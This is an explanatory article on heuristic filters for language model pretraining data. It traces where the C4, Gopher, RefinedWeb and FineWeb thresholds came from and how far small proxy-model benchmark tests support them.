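# Choosing heuristic filter thresholds with small-model benchmark tests

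## Filter rules, thresholds and small-model tests

Heuristic filters are hand-written rules that language model developers use to clean web text before training on it. For each rule, a program counts something on a page, such as words, bullet points or lines that end in a full stop, and keeps or removes the page or a single line based on the count. The rule's threshold is the number at which it switches from keeping text to removing it. Developers chose some thresholds by looking through samples of pages. They chose others by training several small models, each on differently filtered text, and comparing the models' scores on standard tests.

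These filters select text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over billions or trillions of tokens. Only the web supplies that much text at low cost.

### From web crawl to training text

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that gives away copies of the public web. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. The latest release, described in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.20 billion pages collected over two weeks, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed.

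Most raw web text is low quality. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) reported in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that most of the text extracted from Common Crawl was gibberish, menus, error messages and repeated boilerplate rather than natural language. They built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an early cleaned dataset that is still popular. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) at the AI lab DeepMind met the same problem while building a model called Gopher. In *Scaling Language Models*, they complained of machine-generated pages, keyword lists that site owners write for search engines, and social media posts that make little sense out of context.

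Training on such material can make a model worse, but so can discarding too much text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), who built the FineWeb dataset at the AI company Hugging Face, point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that pretraining usually makes only one pass or a few passes over the data, so an overly strict filter can leave too little text to train on. How much filtering helps also depends on the computing budget. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found on small samples of Common Crawl that, with enough compute, models did best with no filtering.

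A typical cleaning pipeline has four or five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A program pulls readable text out of each page's HTML code. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but Penedo's team found too many menus left in them and extracted the text afresh.
2. **Language identification.** A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in the wanted language. This step has a threshold too: C4 required a probability of 0.99 for English, FineWeb a score of 0.65 from a different classifier.
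3. **Heuristic filters.** The hand-written rules remove pages or lines.
4. **Deduplication.** A program finds copies and near-copies and keeps one of each.
5. **Classifier filter.** Some developers add a trained model that scores the remaining pages for quality, and they drop the low scorers.

*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) names RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb as representative pipelines. All three roughly follow this course, though the order can vary. FineWeb's developers, for example, ran one batch of heuristic filters before deduplication and another after it. *FLUX* (2026) says existing Common Crawl pipelines are largely alike in design, and argues that what matters is which filters developers choose and where they set the thresholds.

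The data pool is the text a developer filters, and the removal rate is the share of the pool's tokens that the filter deletes. Mohri and colleagues applied several filters to the same raw pool. Gopher's repetition rule alone left 45.3% of the tokens, a removal rate of 54.7%. A full set of RefinedWeb-style rules left 13%. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline, which also includes deduplication and a classifier filter, left 2.1%.

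A rule's removal rate depends on the pool it is applied to. Gopher's stop-word rule, which requires a couple of very common English words, kept 50.4% of a pool that had not yet gone through language identification. An English filter alone kept 28.2% of the same pool, so much of what the stop-word rule removed was probably not in English. The rule would remove far less from a pool that is already English, so reports of a removal rate should also state which steps came before the rule in the pipeline.

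### The C4 and Gopher rules

Most open corpora are filtered with a combination of the C4 and Gopher rules and then deduplicated, according to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

C4 came first. Raffel and colleagues took the April 2019 crawl and applied these rules, which left about 750 gigabytes of text:

- Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
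- Keep a line only if it has three words or more.
- Remove any line with the word "Javascript", since so many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Remove a page with fewer than five sentences.
- Remove a page that contains any word from a public list of obscenities.
- Remove a page that contains "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill a layout.
- Remove a page that contains a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose.
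- Where the same run of three sentences turns up more than once in the dataset, keep one copy.

Pages also had to meet the English requirement of 0.99. Several of these rules remove whole pages, so a single curly bracket is enough to remove a page of any length. The first rule, usually called the terminal punctuation rule, removes individual lines, so it can shorten a page without deleting it.

The Gopher rules filter whole pages, and nearly all of them have an adjustable threshold. Rae and colleagues applied them to the part of their training data they had scraped from the web themselves.

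| What the program counts | The page stays if the count is |
|---|---|
| Words on the page | 50 to 100,000 |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word | 0.1 or less |
| Ellipses per word | 0.1 or less |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | 90% or less |
| Lines that end with an ellipsis | 30% or less |
| Words with at least one letter in them | 80% or more |
| Stop words, from the list *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | two or more |

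Another thirteen limits cover repetition within a page. Duplicates may make up at most 30% of the lines and 30% of the paragraphs, and duplicate lines and duplicate paragraphs may each contain at most 20% of the page's characters. The other nine limits apply to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The most frequent two-word run may account for at most 20% of the characters, the most frequent three-word run for 18% and the most frequent four-word run for 16%. For runs of five to ten words, the limit applies to all duplicated runs of a given length combined, and it falls by one percentage point with each added word, from 15% to 10%.

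The Gopher team considered training a classifier to recognise good text from a reference collection such as Wikipedia, but chose simple rules because the classifier might remove dialects and the writing of some social groups without anyone noticing. They also considered ranking pages by how well an existing language model predicts them. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. For example, a model that gives every next token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20 on that text. But this method can rank junk highly, since a page that repeats one sentence two hundred times is very easy to predict and so has very low perplexity.

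Xu and colleagues point out that simple rules are transparent and take little compute to run, but capture only a document's surface features.

### A recipe under a threshold of 0.12

A recipe page might have 20 lines: a title, a serving size, twelve ingredients, four short headings and two lines of instructions. Only the instructions end in full stops, so the share of lines that end in punctuation is 2 out of 20, or 0.10.

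One of FineWeb's rules removes any page on which the share of lines ending in punctuation is 0.12 or lower, so it removes the whole recipe, including the instructions. The result doesn't depend on whether the dish is any good, whether the same recipe exists elsewhere, or whether the two sentences explain something that a model would otherwise never learn. A full stop after one of the ingredients would have raised the share to 0.15 and kept the page in the dataset.

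On a 20-line page, the share can only change in steps of 0.05, so every threshold from 0.10 up to just below 0.15 has the same effect. Raising the threshold from 0.11 to 0.13, for example, changes nothing for pages of this length. On a 200-line page, the steps are 0.005, so the same adjustment can matter.

The older rules treat the recipe differently. C4's terminal punctuation rule removes the eighteen unpunctuated lines. If the remaining two lines hold one sentence each, the page then fails the five-sentence minimum. The page passes Gopher's rules in the table above, provided it has at least 50 words. If it has 100 words, twelve of them bare numerals for the quantities, 88% of its words contain a letter, above the required 80%. Even with a bullet point before every ingredient, only 60% of its lines start with one, below the 90% limit.

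Moving the threshold changes which kinds of page survive. The pages below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for their kind.

| Page | Punctuated lines | Share | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.12 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation menu | 0 of 40 | 0.00 | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Price list | 1 of 25 | 0.04 | removed | removed | removed | removed |
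| Recipe | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | kept | removed | removed | removed |
| Poem | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | kept | kept | removed | removed |
| Forum thread | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | kept | kept | kept | removed |
| News report | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | kept | kept | kept | kept |

The choice of punctuation threshold also affects the mix of genres in the data. At 0.05, the rule removes menus and price lists, which few developers would miss. It starts to remove recipes at 0.12 and verse at 0.30. By 0.60, it has removed a lot of ordinary conversation, because people who chat online often leave off the final full stop. Pages within each genre vary, so a rising threshold removes some of a genre before it removes all of it.

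### How the small-model test works

The table cannot tell a developer which column is best. For that, many developers train models and see.

An experiment of this kind is called an ablation: a set of training runs that differ in one choice, here the filter, and agree in everything else. The models are proxy models, small ones that a developer trains only to compare datasets on behalf of a larger model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, describe the standard practice, and filter thresholds are among the choices to which they say it applies. For a threshold it goes like this:

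1. Fix the proxy model's architecture, its size, its training settings and the number of tokens it will read.
2. Make one version of the data for each candidate threshold, and one without the rule for comparison. Leave the rest of the pipeline alone.
3. Draw the same number of tokens at random from each version and train one proxy model on each sample.
4. Give every model the same benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers.
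5. Average each model's results into one number and keep the version of the data with the highest.

That one number is the aggregate score. For a model with accuracies a₁ to a_K on K benchmarks, it is (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K. This simple form gives every benchmark the same weight, however many questions it contains.

On a hard exam with four options per question, a small model may score about 25%, the same as guessing, whatever its training data. Developers therefore prefer early-signal benchmarks, on which small models already score above chance and improve steadily during training. Penedo and colleagues used eight, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible ending for a short passage. Some researchers skip question-answering and compare perplexity on a reference text, or its logarithm, called the loss. Mohri's team used the loss because it gives smoother measurements than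 benchmark accuracy.

Scores also vary by chance because a training run starts from random internal settings and uses the text in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so changing it changes the score even when the data are the same. Penedo's team therefore trained two models on each version of the data, with different seeds and different random samples, and compared the averages.

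Developers accept these drawbacks mainly because full-size tests take so much computation. A common approximation, which Mohri's team also uses, is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The proxy models in FineWeb's filter tests had 1.71 billion parameters and were trained on about 28 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations per model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, as much as some 22,000 proxy runs. Comparing the four thresholds in the table at full size would require training four large models and discarding three.

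The other reason is that there is no agreed definition of good text from which to derive a threshold. Wang and colleagues write that developers have little theory or intuition to guide such decisions. According to Xu and colleagues, the quality of a text also depends on what the developer wants the model to do, on the model itself and on how far its training has got. The recipe may be very useful to a model that will answer cooking questions and almost useless to one that will write software. The small-model test uses a working definition instead, in which the better of two versions of the data is the one that gives the proxy model the higher score on the benchmarks the developer chose.

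## Checking whether a threshold in use was ever tested

Developers copy most heuristic thresholds from earlier pipelines, and the published record rarely shows that whoever first chose the numbers did so with small-model tests. The best-known rule sets do come with training experiments, but those experiments compared whole cleaning stages or whole datasets, each of which involves many thresholds.

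### Tracing a number to its source

The published evidence behind a threshold can sit at one of four levels:

- Value asserted: the developers print the number, perhaps with a reason, and report no training runs.
- Stage tested: they train one model on text from before a cleaning stage and another on text from after it. Any difference in score belongs to all the rules in that stage together.
- Rule set or dataset tested: they train models on the output of several complete rule sets, or on several finished datasets, and compare the scores.
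- Single value tested: they train models on versions of the data that differ only in this one number.

Only a single-value test can show that a 90% limit on bullet-point lines works better than an 80% limit. To find out which level a threshold has reached, trace it back:

1. Find the number in the code or the appendix, and note what it counts. A limit of 5% of a page's words is a different rule from a limit of 5% of its lines.
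2. Follow the citations to the first paper that gives the number without crediting anyone else.
3. In every paper on the way, look for training runs and list everything that differed between the datasets. Often the text extraction or the deduplication differed as well as the filters.
4. Write down the size of the models, the number of training tokens, the metric and the data pool.

The 90% bullet-point limit is one example. *FLUX*, a company preprint from March 2026, lists it among the Gopher rules. Rae and colleagues give the limit in half a sentence of the Gopher paper's appendix and cite no source. Following the citations therefore leads to no training run that varied the number.

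A threshold may have been tested even if no test was reported. Rae's team write that they refined their cleaning stages iteratively, and they may well have tried other values. But outsiders can't evaluate an unreported experiment, so the threshold counts as asserted.

### The original numbers in C4 and Gopher

The C4 thresholds, such as five sentences per page and three words per line, were tested together as part of the whole filtering stage. Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on C4 and on a version that skipped the heuristic filters but kept the English requirement. After further training on tasks such as question answering, summarisation and translation, the model that started from filtered text did better on all of them. Because the two versions differed in every heuristic rule and in deduplication, the result is good evidence for cleaning web text but doesn't help decide whether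 five sentences is a better minimum than three.

Rae and colleagues also ran a stage test, but they measured loss instead of benchmark accuracy. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the output of each cleaning stage and measured its loss on three datasets, including Curation Corpus (summarisation) and LAMBADA (word prediction in passages from books). The heuristic quality filters lowered the loss sharply on all three, and deduplication lowered it further.

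The team cut every dataset to 5 gigabytes to keep the experiment short. At the 4.22 bytes per token they report for their web text, that is about 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly 1/400 of the finished web dataset. They warn that such small samples probably understate the benefit of deduplication, because a larger sample contains more duplicates.

The Gopher rules have 23 thresholds, counting upper and lower limits separately, and the experiment gives no separate result for any of them. The team did publish a sweep of the mix of sources. They trained models on seven combinations of web pages, books, news and C4, and picked one that did well on all their test texts.

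### RefinedWeb and the limits of testing one rule

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) reused Gopher's quality and repetition rules and added rules that delete individual lines. These rules flag lines mostly in capitals, lines with only one word, and counters such as "3 likes". If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, the filter removes the whole page. The team chose the line rules, including the 5% limit, by inspecting the data.

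They then trained models on the raw text, the filtered text and the final, deduplicated text. They judged the models by average accuracy on six benchmarks, because lower perplexity does not always mean better performance on actual tasks.

| Model and training tokens | Raw | Filtered | Filtered and deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 52.7% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
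| 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 57.4% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Filtering added 1.6 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger. The filtering stage contained both Gopher's rules and the new line rules, so the gain can't be attributed to either set alone.

Penedo and colleagues write that the parts of their pipeline are hard to evaluate individually, because most heuristics have no agreed right answer to check against and because a single change may have too small an effect to show up in benchmark scores after training.

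*FLUX* reports what each rule removed from 10,000 crawl files. About 81 billion tokens from those files passed the English filter, and the pages caught by the bullet-point limit held 43 million of them, or 0.05%. Two training sets that differ in 0.05% of their tokens will almost certainly get the same benchmark score, apart from chance variation, so testing a limit of 90% against 80% would probably be wasted effort.

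Other thresholds remove far more. Gopher's 30% limit on duplicate lines removed 11.0 billion tokens, or 14% of the English text. The 5% limit on flagged words, which FLUX also uses, removed 3.0 billion tokens, about 7% of the text that reached that step. A test is much more likely to detect the effect of thresholds like these, and the 5% limit is a good candidate because it was first set by eye.

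Tokens are a better measure than pages for ranking thresholds this way, because page counts can be misleading. In the same FLUX run, Gopher's minimum of 50 words removed 9.0 million pages. Its maximum of 100,000 words removed only about 6,000, but those pages held almost four times as many tokens as the 9.0 million short ones.

### The same filters on other corpora

If the thresholds in the RefinedWeb filters suit web text in general, the filters should also improve datasets that other people built. Penedo and colleagues tested this on four datasets: C4, two releases of the web corpus OSCAR, and The Pile, which mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on each dataset before and after applying the filters. The last column below compares deduplication plus filtering with deduplication alone.

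| Corpus | Before | After filtering | Change | Tokens removed | Change on top of deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's raw text | 52.7% | 54.3% | +1.6 | 50.8% | not measured |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 54.2% | +0.8 | 27.1% | +0.7 |
| C4 | 55.7% | 56.2% | +0.5 | 16.4% | +0.5 |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 55.0% | 55.4% | +0.4 | 25.0% | −0.1 |
| OSCAR-22.01 | 52.7% | 52.3% | −0.4 | 39.8% | −0.2 |

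The filters removed two fifths of OSCAR-22.01, and the score fell by 0.4 points. After the team deduplicated the two OSCAR corpora, filtering did not improve the score on either. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the table does not support using one set of thresholds for every pool, and the team conclude that heuristic filters may need tuning for each source. They had already loosened two rules for The Pile to avoid removing books and code.

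The table also suggests that the removal rate is a poor measure of success. C4 lost the smallest share of its tokens, yet its scores improved more than those of either OSCAR release. Penedo and colleagues found no strong link between how much the filters removed and how much the scores changed.

### Competitions between datasets and rule sets

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a public test bed in which researchers filter a common pool and train models by a fixed recipe. Before building their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, they compared four existing ones by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens of each. Their main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. RefinedWeb came first with 36.9, ahead of RedPajama-V1 (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2). Because of this result, the team adopted RefinedWeb's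 heuristic filters for the rest of their work.

This test compared whole datasets, which differed in more than their filters. RefinedWeb's developers extracted text from the HTML, while the other three datasets used Common Crawl's ready-made text files. In a separate experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues held the RefinedWeb filters constant and changed only the extraction. The ready-made text scored 20.7, and the text from RefinedWeb's extractor scored 24.5. That 3.8-point gap is larger than RefinedWeb's 2.7-point lead over C4. The two experiments used different model sizes, so the gap can't be subtracted from the lead, but extraction could explain a good part of it. Li and colleagues say that extraction may partly explain why the other datasets did worse.

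DataComp-LM did use benchmarks to tune a threshold, but for its classifier filter, not for a heuristic filter. In this test, again at 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the top 10% of pages scored 41.0, the top 15% scored 39.8 and the top 20% scored 38.7.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares rule sets more cleanly. Its second dataset, RedPajama-V2, leaves the web text largely unfiltered and attaches 46 measurements to each page so that other developers can set their own thresholds. To show how much that choice matters, the team filtered the dataset in many ways and trained a 468-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each version. The results below come from a single 2023 crawl. The rank score combines a version's position on each benchmark, and higher is better. Paloma is a collection of test texts from many domains.

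| Filtering | Mean accuracy | Rank score | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 0.594 | 31.1 |
| Near-copies removed, C4 rules | 36.8% | 0.622 | 56.9 |
| Near-copies removed, all Gopher rules | 37.6% | 0.700 | 34.5 |
| Near-copies removed, Gopher rules without the repetition limits, Wikipedia-based filter | 37.2% | 0.639 | 38.2 |
| Near-copies removed, Gopher repetition limits only, Wikipedia-based filter | 37.5% | 0.633 | 36.0 |

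With the same deduplication, the full Gopher set beat the C4 set by 0.8 points. Of the published comparisons described here, this one best isolates the effect of Gopher's rules. The advantage over unfiltered text is harder to interpret because the unfiltered version also kept its near-duplicates.

Part of the ranking depends on the metric. Weber and colleagues conclude that Gopher's basic rules work better than its repetition limits. In this table, the basic rules have the better rank score, but the repetition limits have better mean accuracy and perplexity. The unfiltered crawl has the lowest perplexity on Paloma, so a developer who judged by that alone would have applied no filter. The team attributes the unfiltered crawl's low perplexity partly to Paloma's wide range of domains.

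The choice of pool also affected accuracy. When the team applied the C4 rules to nine crawls instead of one, mean accuracy was 35.3% rather than 36.8%, a bigger difference than the one between the C4 and Gopher rules. In larger models, with 1.6 billion parameters, the full Gopher set again did better than the basic rules alone (50.0% against 47.9%). None of these runs changed one threshold while keeping the others fixed.

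### Inheritance in Olmo 3 and FLUX

Newer pipelines still use the old thresholds. Olmo 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has a web-cleaning pipeline that closely follows DataComp-LM's. Olmo 3's pipeline can therefore be traced back through DataComp-LM and RefinedWeb to Gopher.

These rules now affect a great deal of text. Olmo 3's developers used heuristic steps to remove 76% of 252.6 billion web documents. Length limits removed 40% of the pool, symbol rules 22%, repetition rules 13% and address blocklists 1%. These shares are high partly because the team ran the English filter afterwards. FLUX runs it first, and its Gopher rules removed only 6% of the original tokens.

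Olmo 3's developers did test some additions. They tried a set of rules from MADLAD-400, a multilingual web dataset, for spotting suspicious sentences and found that only two improved the data. One targets sentences with many capitalised words, and the other targets a list of telltale patterns. Testing individual rules is close to testing individual threshold values. The same team trained swarms of 30-million-parameter models to choose the mix of topics and sources, so the effort went to the mixture, as it had at DeepMind.

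*FLUX* repeats Gopher's numbers unchanged, including all thirteen repetition limits. Its developers compared four complete configurations, training one model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens of each:

| Configuration | Tokens left after deduplication | Mean score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists and language identification only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| Plus Gopher's rules, limits on character types and C4's obscenity rule | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
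| Plus line cleaning and further page rules | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| Obscenity rule dropped, more line cleaning added | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The three better configurations all use the same Gopher thresholds, so comparing them doesn't test those thresholds. For their classifier filters, the same developers tried five pairs of cut-offs and kept the pair with the best score, much as DataComp-LM's team had done. Classifier cut-offs are easier to test because each filter has only one or two, and they determine what happens to most of the remaining text, so changing them makes a measurable difference. The effect of a heuristic rule set is spread over two dozen thresholds, many of which do very little.

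### How far a winning rule set supports its thresholds

Developers who copy the Gopher thresholds can reasonably argue that an untuned threshold can still be good, since a rule set that performs well is some evidence for its individual rules. If the 30% limit on duplicate lines did serious harm, a set that removes 14% of its English text through that one rule would struggle to outperform other sets. The Gopher rules have also done well when used by different groups. They lowered the loss in DeepMind's experiment, formed part of the filter that raised accuracy for RefinedWeb, and beat the C4 rules on RedPajama-V2.

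The defence is strongest for thresholds that remove a lot of text. A set containing a rule that removes only 0.05% of the tokens would win whether that rule helped or hurt. A good set can also contain harmful rules. FLUX's second configuration included C4's obscenity rule and beat the nearly unfiltered text by about 2.5 points. The developers later dropped that rule and added new line rules at the same time. Both the score and the amount of text went up, but it is uncertain which change was responsible.

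A filter set that wins a benchmark test may not have the best available thresholds. It beat only the alternatives the team tried, and those rarely included the same rules with different thresholds.

The computation required is only part of the reason nobody has filled this gap. Testing two alternative values for each of Gopher's 23 thresholds, with two seeds per value, would take 92 runs. With proxy models like FineWeb's, that is about half a percent of the computation for one full-size model, which a large laboratory could spare. But most of the results would probably be too close to show which value is better, so it makes more sense to test the few thresholds that remove the most text. FineWeb's developers did test individual thresholds, for their own rules.

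The teams behind Gopher, RefinedWeb and DataComp-LM all trained models to check their data, but none published a sweep of the heuristic thresholds that later developers copied. The Gopher team measured loss, while DataComp-LM's team chose RefinedWeb's rules because of benchmark scores. The common account that all three teams tuned their filter thresholds by benchmark is therefore only partly true.

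| Pipeline | Source of the heuristic thresholds | Level of test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | Its own developers | Stage | Task scores after further training |
| Gopher (2021) | Its own developers | Stage | Loss on three texts |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Gopher, plus line rules from manual inspection | Stage, also on four other corpora | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
| DataComp-LM (2024) | RefinedWeb | Dataset | Rescaled accuracy on 22 tasks |
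| RedPajama-V2 (2024) | C4, Gopher and others, as options for users | Rule set | Mean accuracy, rank score and perplexity |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DataComp-LM, plus two rules from MADLAD-400 | Inherited from DataComp-LM; single rules for the additions | As for DataComp-LM; separate ablations for the additions |
| FLUX (2026) | Gopher, plus page and line rules | Rule set | Mean score on nine benchmarks |

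## Proposing thresholds and testing them: the FineWeb procedure

FineWeb is the best-documented case of developers testing individual thresholds. Penedo and colleagues used Gopher's thresholds unchanged for their first round of cleaning. They then tested several of C4's rules one at a time, devised new rules with their own thresholds, and published a score for every candidate. They describe the work in their paper and in a longer web report, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. The two accounts conflict in places, and some of the conflicts matter to anyone copying the rules or repeating the tests.

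### The model, the benchmarks and the cost

The team used the same proxy model in every filter test. It used Meta's published Llama design, with 24 layers and 1.71 billion parameters. The web report gives 1.82 billion parameters. The difference is about the size of the table that converts tokens into numbers, so the web report's figure may include that table twice.

Each run trained on about 28 billion tokens, roughly the amount that earlier research recommends for a model of this size, in some 13,000 updates of about 2 million tokens each. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 500 updates and then fell gradually to a tenth of that. Other values would probably work as well, provided they stay the same for every version of the data. Each version's score was the average of its two runs.

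Five of the eight benchmarks test everyday common sense (HellaSwag, CommonSense QA, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande), two contain school-level science questions (ARC and OpenBook QA), and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. All eight are early-signal benchmarks, and the team also wanted scores to vary little between random samples of the same dataset. They cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions. An evaluation then took less than five minutes on eight GPUs, so they could score a model repeatedly during training. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned similar requirements into numerical tests for their later multilingual dataset, *FineWeb2*, and kept 84 of the 197 benchmarks they tried.

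The FineWeb paper reports training more than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 H100 GPU-hours in total and included some runs of 350 billion tokens. The compute needed for a single filter test is easier to estimate from another experiment in the web report, in which Hugging Face trained 192 similar models on 27 billion tokens each. That took over 60,000 GPU-hours, or a little more than 310 per model. At this rate, testing one candidate threshold with two runs takes about 650 GPU-hours, and testing sixteen candidates takes about 10,000.

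The team also learned from the 192 models that some crawls produce much worse models than others, though they could not find out why. This variation was a good reason to run the filter tests on a single crawl. They chose 2019-18 (Common Crawl labels its crawls by year and week), the crawl that Raffel and colleagues turned into C4. This let them compare their filters with C4 on pages of the same age.

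The starting pool was already fairly clean. The team had removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept only English pages, applied Gopher's quality and repetition rules, and deduplicated the crawl. Every score below therefore measures what a rule adds after Gopher's rules, so a rule that catches many of the same pages would look weaker in this test than on raw text.

### C4's rules, one at a time

At this stage FineWeb matched RefinedWeb on the aggregate score, but C4, a far smaller dataset from 2019, still did better on some benchmarks. Its lead was clearest on HellaSwag, one of the least noisy of the eight, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. The team applied C4's filtering rules to their own version of the crawl and measured the effect on the HellaSwag score.

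| C4 rules applied | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal punctuation | about 30% | largest gain from a single rule |
| Length limits | 4.3% | small gain |
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", "Javascript", cookie and terms-of-use notices | under 0.5% each | no separate runs |
| All except terminal punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than terminal punctuation alone |
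| All of the above | not reported | matches C4 |

The team left C4's obscenity rule off their list. They skipped separate runs for the rules that removed less than 0.5%, but adopted those rules as part of the group.

The FineWeb team rejected the terminal punctuation rule because it removed too much text, although it produced the largest gain of any single rule. The other rules together performed better than this rule alone and removed about a quarter as much text. Applying all the rules gave the best HellaSwag score, but the team accepted a lower score to keep far more tokens.

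The user bpwl0121 asked about this choice on the dataset's discussion page, in *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, and guessed that the team had its own punctuation filter. A team member confirmed this. The team's filter scored 0.428, compared with 0.425 for C4's, and removed less data.

C4's rule deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation, including the headings and list items of a good article. FineWeb's rule deletes a page only if hardly any of its lines end in punctuation, so it removed about 10% of the tokens instead of 30%.

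### A failed deduplication and two versions of one crawl

The team needed examples of better and worse web text to invent such rules. They found these examples by accident while working out why a deduplication had gone wrong.

FineWeb uses MinHash to find near-copies. MinHash splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If two pages share a fraction s of their five-word runs, each fingerprint matches with probability s, and the method catches the pair with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This probability is 77% for s = 0.75 and 98.8% for s = 0.85.

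The team first deduplicated all 96 crawls together, working backwards from the newest. A page in an old crawl was kept only if no later crawl contained a near-copy of it. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in total. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

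To find out why, the team took one old crawl, 2013-48, and trained models on two parts of it:

- **Kept pages:** the 31 billion tokens that had survived.
- **Removed pages:** the roughly 460 billion tokens that had not. The team deduplicated these among themselves first, which left 171 billion.

A model trained on 28 billion tokens from the removed pages performed better than one trained on the same number from the kept pages. In the samples the team inspected, the kept pages contained more advertisements, jumbled keyword lists and badly formatted text.

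The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. If an article from 2013 was still online years later, a later crawl also contained it, and the program deleted the 2013 copy. A spam page that disappeared in 2014 had no later copy, so it stayed. The dataset still had the article, but what remained of the old crawl was mostly pages with no later copy. The team offer a similar hypothesis, that pages with no match in any other crawl may be of lower quality or simply unusual.

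The FineWeb team then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's score. They now had two versions of the 2013-48 crawl, a separately deduplicated one they called "high-quality" and a globally deduplicated one they called "low-quality". According to the web report, they also did this with a second old crawl, 2015-22.

Here, a large body of text is high quality if a proxy model trained on it scores well on the eight benchmarks. Nobody had graded individual pages. The two versions differ by whether a page had a near-copy in a later crawl.

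The versions also overlap, because a page that survived global deduplication would normally survive separate deduplication too. By the token counts above, these pages make up about 31 of the 202 billion tokens in the high-quality version, or 15%. Comparing the two versions therefore slightly understates the difference between the pages that global deduplication kept and those it removed.

This way of defining quality has a weakness because it uses the same benchmarks to choose the better version and, later, to test whether a new rule helps. If those benchmarks don't measure the value of some kind of useful page, neither stage will prevent a rule from removing it.

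### From histograms to thresholds

A property may also differ between the two versions without doing any harm. Short lines, for instance, might be common on defunct sites just because of how people designed pages in 2013. The comparison can only suggest rules, and the training runs then have to test them. The whole procedure, combining the paper with the web report, goes like this:

1. Compute a large set of statistics for every page in both versions. The team used more than 50, including the number of lines, the mean length of lines and words, and several measures of repetition.
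2. For each statistic, compare its distribution in the two versions and keep the statistics that differ most.
3. Draw the two histograms on top of each other and look for a range of values that is much more common in the low-quality version.
4. Put the threshold at the edge of that range, by eye.
5. Apply the rule to a different crawl, here 2019-18, and train proxy models on the result.

For step 2, the web report names the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance pages would have to move along the scale to turn one histogram into the other. If a tenth of the pages had to move from 0.8 to 0.1 and the rest stayed put, the distance would be 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. For a single statistic, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx, where F(x) is the share of pages with a value of x or less.

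The distance has the same units as the statistic. A difference of five characters in mean line length gives a distance of 5, while the distance for a share between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Anyone who ranks fifty statistics by distance should first put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation.

Step 4 leaves the most room for judgement. Suppose the share of lines ending in punctuation had these distributions (the figures are invented):

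| Share of lines ending in punctuation | High-quality version | Low-quality version |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | 8% of pages | 20% of pages |
| 0.12 to 0.40 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 30% | 28% |
| Above 0.70 | 45% | 32% |

A cautious developer would set the threshold at 0.12, which removes only the pages in the first row, or 20% of the low-quality version and 8% of the better one. Step 3, read literally, would also allow a threshold of 0.40, because the low-quality version has more pages in the second row too. But raising the threshold that far would remove another 17% of the better version along with another 20% of the low-quality one.

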